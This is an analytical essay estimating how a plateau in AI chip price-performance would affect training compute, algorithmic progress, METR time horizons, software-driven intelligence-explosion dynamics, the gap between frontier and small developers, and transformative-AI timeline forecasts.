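Much of the expected efficiency gain had arrived by late 2026. The largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and the largest sites draw close to a gigawatt. That works out to about 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, or 0.8 if cooling adds 20%, compared with 1.7 in the 2024 study. If efficiency stalled at this level, the 2030 run would need about 10 gigawatts. A company with 8 gigawatts could train a model with about 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 80% of the original target.

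Chip production looks like less of an obstacle than it did in 2024. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in an 8.6-month run would take about 11 million H100-equivalents at 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation, and manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. It would be harder for one developer to gather 11 million in a connected network and use them for a single run. Colossus 2 has about a seventh of that number, and Hyperion should have a third in 2028.

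Beyond 2030, efficiency becomes more important as suitable sites and grid connections run out. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from a research institute for the electricity industry, expects data centres to use 9–17% of US electricity by 2030, up from 4–5% now. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, works out what happens when the power supply is fixed. If efficiency grows at a continuous rate g, the total compute delivered over t years, measured in years of operation at the original rate, is:

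(e^(gt) − 1) ÷ g

If efficiency grows 40% a year, a site that always has the latest chips delivers as much compute in a decade as it would in 83 years at its starting rate, compared with 10 years' worth if efficiency doesn't grow. Lu's efficiency term also includes software, number formats and model design, so a plateau in chips alone would produce a total between these two.

### What could offset a plateau

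Several changes could replace some of the lost hardware progress. The table compares their best-case gains with price-performance growth of 49% a year.

| Change | One-time gain | Equivalent hardware progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chips last six years instead of four | 1.1-fold | 0.2 years |
| Best run length rises from 8.6 to 10.9 months | 1.3-fold | 0.6 years |
| Utilisation rises from 40% to 60% | 1.5-fold | 1.0 year |
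| Suppliers give up nearly all their profit | 2.5-fold | 2.3 years |

Together these would increase training compute about 5-fold, enough to offset roughly four years of a complete plateau. This is an upper limit because it assumes that all of them happen in full. The longer runs would also cost more and leave fewer chips for other work.

Keeping chips in use for longer adds little compute while sales are growing. With sales rising 1.7-fold a year, chips between four and six years old add only about 9% to the total, because the industry bought so few of them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* ignores retirements for a similar reason. If sales were constant, keeping chips for six years instead of four would add 50%. Longer lifetimes therefore help most when sales are constant, which is also when developers have the fewest other options.

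Lower supplier margins offer the largest but least certain gain. In a discussion of his essay, Nesov estimated that suppliers' avoidable profit makes up at most 60% of the cost of a complete training system, so removing it would make systems up to 2.5 times cheaper. A plateau could lower margins by giving competitors time to catch up with Nvidia's best chip, which would give buyers alternatives. But in late 2026 Nvidia was still selling everything it could make at a gross margin of nearly 75%.

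Building more chip factories is the only offset that could continue for many years. A commenter on Nesov's essay argued that he had overlooked this, and suggested long-run growth of 1.3-fold a year in chip production and 1.2-fold in hardware efficiency, or 1.56-fold in total. In a plateau, only the 1.3-fold growth in production would remain. Nesov replied that making more wafers does not make a training system cheaper, and so does not help when cost is the limit. This is true if chips sell for roughly what they cost to make, but during a shortage like that of 2026, more factories would also lower prices.

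Chipmakers can also shift factory capacity from other products to AI chips, but there may not be much left to shift. The commenter estimated in 2025 that AI used only 5–10% of TSMC's most advanced production. By the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, made up 68% of TSMC's revenue. The two figures measure different things, but AI's share appears to have grown a lot.

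### Full stop, halved growth and a memory stall

A hardware plateau could be complete, partial or limited to one component. The table shows the effect of each over four years. The first delay assumes that run length and spending stay on trend, and the second assumes that run length is constant and spending grows 70% a year.

| Case | Price-performance growth per year | Training compute growth, spending on trend | Delay, spending on trend | Delay, spending up 70% a year |
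|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 0% | 3.4-fold | 1.3 years | 3.0 years |
| Growth halves | 22% | 4.1-fold | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |
| Memory stalls | 37% | 4.6-fold | 0.2 years | 0.4 years |

A full stop is the least likely case in the next few years, because Rubin is already on sale and TSMC has announced better processes through 2029. Even if progress did stop, the supply of compute would keep growing for a while. If chips last four years and sales had been growing 2.5-fold a year before both chip performance and annual purchases froze, the number of working chips would still grow about 2.5-fold over the next three years, because each year's purchases would replace a much smaller batch bought four years earlier. Growth would end once each year's purchases only replaced the chips that wore out.

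If growth halved, price-performance would double every 3.4 years instead of every 1.7. This is realistic, since some measured rates are already about that low. Coyle and Hampton found growth of 21% a year for GPUs at 32 bits between 2015 and 2022, and the move from the H100 to Blackwell Ultra improved price-performance at 16 bits by roughly 25% a year. If lower precision and extra dies stop contributing, a rate close to this could become normal. After four years, training compute would then be 2.2 times lower than without the slowdown, a difference that could be hard to notice among year-to-year changes in spending.

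A stall in memory bandwidth looks mild at first and gets worse. Suppose a training job spends 10% of its time on steps that memory limits, and only arithmetic keeps getting cheaper. Arithmetic per dollar grows 4.9-fold in four years, but the whole job gains less:

1 ÷ (0.9 ÷ 4.9 + 0.1) = 3.5

Growth slows from 37% a year to about 20% a year in the following four years, and the total gain cannot exceed tenfold. Developers could delay the slowdown by redesigning models to use memory less, and chip designers could spend less on arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle.

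Forecasters have exaggerated the memory bottleneck before. *The Transistor Cliff* (2023), Sarah Constantin's article in Asterisk, described a scenario in which slow memory would let training compute grow only 3-fold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. By Nesov's estimates, the largest models trained in 2024 already used about 15 times as much compute as GPT-4, which was trained in 2022. The scenario extrapolated the bandwidth of ordinary memory rather than that of the stacked memory in accelerators. Each added chip also has its own memory, so a cluster's total bandwidth grows with its size.

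A shortage of memory could harm training more than slow memory would. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that packaging and high-bandwidth memory, not processor dies, limited AI chip production in 2025. If memory output stopped growing, manufacturers could make more accelerators only by giving each one less memory, as Nvidia is reportedly considering for Rubin Ultra. The number of chips, which has been the largest source of growth in the physical account, would then grow more slowly too.

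Slow memory would also affect training indirectly, through the chips developers need to run models. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure comes from an index that also counts memory and communication between chips. Without improvements in those two, developers would need more chips to serve the same number of users. Demand for generated text already seems to be growing faster than supply, so developers would probably take some of those chips from training.

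## What slower compute growth would do to AI capabilities

A hardware plateau would slow AI progress only moderately as long as developers kept raising their spending at the current rate. It would slow progress far more once spending growth fell. How much more depends on whether researchers can keep improving algorithms without a growing supply of compute, and the evidence on that is mixed.

The most useful capability measure here is the time horizon, because researchers have modelled how it depends on compute. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on software and research tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length is the model's 50% time horizon, so a model with a two-hour horizon completes about half the tasks that take people two hours.

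### How compute affects the time horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built their model from two equations. One relates the time horizon to training:

time horizon = F(A × C)

C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms, so doubling either has the same effect. The other equation describes how fast algorithms improve:

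dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, and λ determines how much extra progress more experiments bring. The exponent β reflects ideas getting harder to find as algorithms improve. The equation has no term for researchers, human or AI, so in this model AI researchers cannot speed up progress on a fixed number of chips.

Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If the numerator grows faster than the denominator, algorithmic progress speeds up until A catches up. The growth rate therefore settles at:

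growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

With compute growing as quickly as it does now, this adjustment takes months rather than years. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of a developer's research compute, the two equations combine into:

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Both time horizons and OpenAI's research compute grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025, which is possible in this model only if γ was constant too. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons. These are continuous rates, so half of fivefold growth is about 2.2-fold (√5).

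Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant using two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family were trained in nearly the same way but with different amounts of compute. If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give straight lines with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups of data, or 95% after correcting for the larger models having too little training data for their size. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much compute gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

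This is modest support, because most time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, METR used a less careful procedure than usual for the Llama models, and the line flattens slightly at the top. The test also covers only the first equation. It holds the algorithms constant, so it can't show whether they would improve more slowly with less compute.

Adding human researchers to the model slightly reduces the predicted slowdown. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would reduce time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Other estimates put staff growth at leading laboratories at about 2.3-fold a year, which would make the reduction about 40%.

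### The forecast and the effect of a plateau

Whitfill and colleagues forecast time horizons using OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, as reported in 2025. In this scenario, compute keeps growing at about the old rate until 2028 and then slows. AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the slowdown delays the same milestone by seven years. The delay is longer because the 80% time horizon starts out shorter, so more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown.

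The delays would be longer if γ falls as compute grows, which the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data may suggest. In that case, AI would reach a one-week time horizon at 50% reliability seven years late instead of two.

All of these forecasts assume that FLOP per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate, so a plateau would add further delay. A simple illustration shows how much. Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months while compute grows fivefold a year. Under the proportional model:

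new doubling time = 4 months × ln 5 ÷ ln(new yearly growth of compute)

If price-performance stayed frozen and spending stayed on trend, compute would grow 3.4-fold a year (as the previous section calculated), and the time horizon's doubling time would rise to about 5.3 months. After four years, the time horizon would have doubled about nine times instead of twelve. The twelfth doubling would come about 16 months late, and training compute would reach its four-year trend level late by the same amount.

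The plateau slows capability growth much more when spending is nearly flat. If spending grows only 1.2-fold a year, the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every 11 months with hardware progress of 49% a year and about every 35 months without it. Going from one-week to one-month tasks takes roughly two doublings, so it would take less than two years with that hardware progress and nearly six years without it.

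### Recent progress is faster than the model implies

According to METR's figures, cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), the time horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 as a whole but every 131 days since 2023, a 1.5-fold increase in the growth rate. If growth in time horizons were strictly proportional to growth in compute, compute growth would have had to rise from fivefold to 11-fold a year (5^1.5).

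Epoch AI's data shows no sign that growth in training compute sped up so much. However, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that there is little data on the training compute of AI models since 2024. The model also depends on total research compute, and final training runs made up only about 10% of OpenAI's in 2024. A surge in experiments could therefore have gone unnoticed, although an 11-fold yearly increase would be hard to reconcile with chip sales and reported spending.

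A one-time improvement more plausibly explains part of the gap. Starting in 2024, developers trained models to reason at length before answering. By one estimate, this improved models as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute (the compute used in the first and usually largest stage of training). At a slope of 0.45 doublings of the time horizon per doubling of compute, that would add about 1.5 doublings. Over three years, doubling every 131 days instead of every 196 adds about 2.8 doublings, so reasoning could account for roughly half of the difference.

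The acceleration is good evidence against using the proportional model to predict progress over a year or two, but weaker evidence against using it for longer periods. If reasoning was a one-time gain, the doubling time should lengthen again. If the doubling time stays near four months while compute growth is steady, the model omits something important, and AI's own contribution to research would be an obvious candidate.

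### Whether better algorithms need more compute

In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. If those gains were available at any scale of compute, algorithmic progress could continue during a plateau and make up for much of the lost hardware progress.

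Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that most of the gains depend on scale. They trained small language models and removed or replaced one improvement at a time, such as the optimizer or the method for encoding word positions. Most of the improvements saved less than half of the compute, and together they increased training efficiency less than tenfold. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains predicts a 21.7-fold improvement over an older design, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold.

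The large gains came from replacing the LSTM, an older design that processes text one piece at a time, with the transformer used in current models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a moderate level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the compute of typical notable models in 2023 puts an early transformer's advantage at a factor of 352. Most of that advantage appeared because developers used more compute, with no further change in the basic design.

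A better balance between model size and training data gave another 3.7-fold gain at the 2023 scale. On a logarithmic scale, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct to these two changes. They conclude that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress. Some improvements might look useless in small experiments, so developers without enough compute might never discover them.

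The 88% figure is uncertain because the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, far smaller than the models of 2023. A small error in the slope for LSTMs becomes large when extrapolated to models of that size, although the two changes kept a majority share when the team varied the difference in slopes by 25%. The experiments also didn't test changes to training data, which may be a major source of progress, and included no methods developed after 2023.

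The measured rate of improvement also depends on the baseline. When Gundlach and colleagues compare transformers that use only some of their parameters for each token with LSTMs, the transformers seem to improve by 63% a year because their advantage grows with scale. The same models have a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers, so their growth rate against that baseline is zero. Projecting the 63% forward may count compute growth twice.

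*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) expresses the disagreement with a straight-line model:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Better algorithms that raise b add the same amount of capability at every compute budget, while those that raise k help large training runs more than small ones. The main estimates in that paper assume that only b changes, but the possibility that k changes matters most for predicting what happens when compute stops growing.

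Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula for capability, min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic progress and T is training compute. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 while T stays at 10 leaves capability at 100, because the new algorithms would need more compute to be useful.

They also offer an explanation more favourable to continued progress. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. During a plateau, they would have a strong reason to look for algorithms that make better use of the compute they have. We can't tell from the historical record how well such a search would go, because frontier developers have not had to rely on one.

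The middle column of the table uses the proportional model. The last column assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a common estimate for training, regardless of compute. Both columns start from a four-month doubling time, and "hardware progress" means an improvement of 49% a year.

| Scenario | Compute growth per year | Doubling time if algorithms need compute | Doubling time if they do not |
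|---|---|---|---|
| Current trend | 5.0-fold | 4.0 months | 4.0 months |
| Plateau, spending on trend | 3.4-fold | 5.3 months | 4.7 months |
| Hardware progress, spending up 1.2-fold | 1.8-fold | 11 months | 6.4 months |
| Plateau, spending up 1.2-fold | 1.2-fold | 35 months | 8.5 months |
| No compute growth | None | Never doubles | 9.9 months |

The assumption about algorithms hardly matters while spending is on trend, but it changes the doubling time by a factor of four when both hardware and spending are nearly flat. The scaling experiments are good evidence that the last column is too optimistic. The middle column is probably too pessimistic when compute hardly grows, because developers could redirect their research and some algorithmic gains work at every scale.

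### Software-driven acceleration

Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, and others argue that AI progress could speed up even without more compute. AI systems would take over AI research, and each improvement in efficiency would let the same chips run more of these systems. Drawing on Davidson's work, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates a roughly even chance that such a feedback loop would accelerate progress.

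Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains the mathematics. The starting point is the research equation above, with research labour in place of experimental compute. If AI does all the research, the amount of labour equals compute times efficiency, or C × A. Substituting this gives:

dA/dt ∝ C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

With compute constant, the growth rate of A rises over time if the return λ/β exceeds 1, meaning that doubling the research effort more than doubles efficiency. Otherwise, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI workforce, and progress slows.

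Tadepalli compares published estimates of this return, including those by Davidson and Houlden and by Ho and Whitfill.

| Evidence | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Recent AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

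The estimates centre near or above 1, but nearly all the ranges extend both above and below it. Tadepalli's own figure divides the growth in efficiency by the growth in research staff. It relies mainly on how quickly the compute needed to run a model at a given level of performance has fallen, because that determines how many AI researchers a chip can support.

Efficiency alone isn't enough in his model. AI must also become able to do a growing share of research tasks, because the tasks it can't do hold back the whole process, however many AI researchers there are. He estimates from METR's time horizons that this share is probably growing fast enough. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. He stresses that this is not a probability, because the result depends on input ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. Uncertainty about efficiency growth has by far the largest effect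 on the result.

The model counts the compute that runs AI researchers but omits the compute needed for their experiments and for training new models. In a hardware plateau, a shortage of that compute would be the most important obstacle. A million AI researchers with excellent ideas could still have to wait for chips to test those ideas.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to measure how well research labour can replace compute, and got opposite answers from two versions of its model. In the basic version, labour and compute replace each other easily, so a software-driven acceleration could continue without more chips. In the other, which accounts for frontier experiments needing more compute as models grow, extra researchers are almost useless without extra compute. The data on research compute and wages were too limited to decide between the two.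 *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also mentions that slow growth in compute or data could slow software progress.

Cunningham and colleagues calculated whether the feedback loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measured capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. One extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. The next step was to compare this with what recent models have done. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, after a gain of 16 points since early 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still in doubt:

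4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9% per point

That is well below 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gains. By this calculation, progress would slow if compute stopped growing today. But newer models seem to help researchers more per point than older ones, so the result may not hold for long. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

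These models also hold compute constant, which is more restrictive than a hardware plateau would be. If spending stayed on trend, compute would still grow 3.4-fold a year, and AI researchers would have more chips for experiments every year. Software-driven acceleration would be harder if hardware plateaued and spending were flat too.

The time needed to train each new model limits how fast progress can accelerate. Ord shows that capability can approach infinity in a finite time, as some models predict it will, only if the time for one cycle of improvement falls rapidly towards zero. That can't happen if every cycle includes a training run lasting weeks or months, though progress could still become very fast. Without faster chips, a developer could shorten the run only by using more efficient algorithms, more of its existing chips or a smaller model.

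### AI-assisted chip design

AI could also help end a plateau by improving chips. According to Ord, Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec around 2000 modelled intelligence explosions in which AI labour speeds up Moore's law. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out that chips and chip-design software already form a feedback loop, since better chips run better design tools.

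More research labour could help a lot in principle. If AI increased the effective number of chip researchers tenfold, that would equal 3.3 doublings of research effort, or about 33 years of growth at the rate Bloom and colleagues found.

AI can improve the software that runs on existing chips almost immediately, and researchers have already used it to find a more efficient method of multiplying matrices. Redesigning a chip for an existing manufacturing process takes longer, because the manufacturer still has to make and test it. Developing a new process takes longest, currently five to seven years at TSMC. That time includes building equipment and raising the share of chips that work, which AI can't do by simulation alone. AI would therefore be more likely to shorten a plateau that began in the next few years through chip design and software than through smaller transistors. The physical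 limits discussed earlier would still apply.

Better models can also increase compute by earning more revenue, which developers spend on more chips to train still better models. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in the fullest version of their model. A plateau weakens the loop because a dollar of revenue buys no more compute than it did the year before.

### Who gains when the largest developers slow down

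A plateau would affect large and small developers differently. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a frontier developer with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000 on training. They measure performance by loss, the average error in predicting the next token, using a standard relation between loss and compute:

loss = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Both developers start with $1,000 and benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. The frontier developer also raises its spending about 3.6-fold a year, so it pulls ahead at first. But loss can never fall below 1.7, and extra compute helps less as a model approaches that limit. The gap in loss therefore peaks and then shrinks, even though the difference in spending keeps growing.

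Setting the hardware growth in their formula to zero shows what a plateau would do.

| | Hardware improves 1.4-fold a year | Plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Years until the gap is largest | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Largest gap in loss | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Gap after ten years | 0.09 | 0.15 |

If frontier spending keeps growing, a plateau preserves the large developer's lead for longer, because the small developer loses half of what was lowering its costs and has only better algorithms to help it catch up. If frontier spending stops growing too, both developers improve at the same rate and the gap narrows as they approach the limit.

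People who only want to run a model catch up much faster. According to the estimate Gundlach and colleagues use, the price of running a model of a given quality has fallen at least ninefold a year, and it would still fall about 6.4-fold a year without the 1.4-fold hardware gain. By 2025, the best models in a fixed, low price range had moved closer to the best models overall on a benchmark of general knowledge and reasoning. The evidence for training was inconclusive. There, the gap between small and large models may have been constant or growing.

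The prediction that small developers will catch up depends heavily on using loss as the measure. In the time-horizon model, a given percentage increase in compute always lengthens the time horizon by a fixed percentage, so the time horizon has no upper limit. After ten years, the frontier developer in this example has about 340,000 times as much compute. Its loss is only 0.09 lower, but with a slope of 0.45, its time horizon would be more than 300 times as long. A small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in ability because a model that makes slightly fewer errors per step can complete much longer tasks.

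The model also assumes that everyone benefits equally from better algorithms. But a team that included the three researchers found that transformers help most at large scale, which would favour the frontier developer. Companies can also keep new methods secret. The researchers acknowledge that training an AI on its own output or through trial and error could break the pattern, since the AI would no longer be learning only to imitate a fixed body of human text.

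### Hardware assumptions in timeline forecasts

Hardware was central to the best-known early forecast of transformative AI, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors. Cotra estimated how much compute training such an AI would take, partly by comparison with the human brain, and projected when someone could afford it. She assumed that price-performance would double about every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every two to three years. Her median date was around 2050.

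Cotra assumed that hardware price-performance would grow 32% a year, which makes compute 16 times cheaper over a decade. A ten-year plateau would remove that gain. Algorithms improving at the rate she assumed would take 8 to 12 years to make up for it, but at the newer estimate of threefold a year they would take about 2.5 years. The hardware assumption therefore mattered a great deal in her model, largely because she assumed slow algorithmic progress. Price-performance has since grown faster than she assumed, at 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. In 2022 she moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040, but mainly for reasons unrelated to chips, such as a lower bar for what counts as transformative.

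Newer forecasts give more weight to AI's contribution to research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a model of the kind Ord describes, in which AI progress feeds back into research. Compute growth is an input to the model, so slower hardware progress affects its forecast dates only by reducing the compute available for training, experiments and AI researchers. Gundlach and colleagues criticize *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the same group, for assuming that training efficiency improves smoothly regardless of the amount of compute.

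A forecast is less sensitive to hardware if it assumes that algorithms improve independently of compute. Suppose a forecaster expects a milestone in four years by extrapolating a four-month doubling time. If price-performance stopped improving now and spending stayed on trend, the milestone would arrive about 8 months late under that assumption, and about 16 months late if algorithmic progress depended on compute. Both delays are small compared with the uncertainty in the forecasts. Only a plateau combined with much slower growth in spending would delay the milestone by several years.
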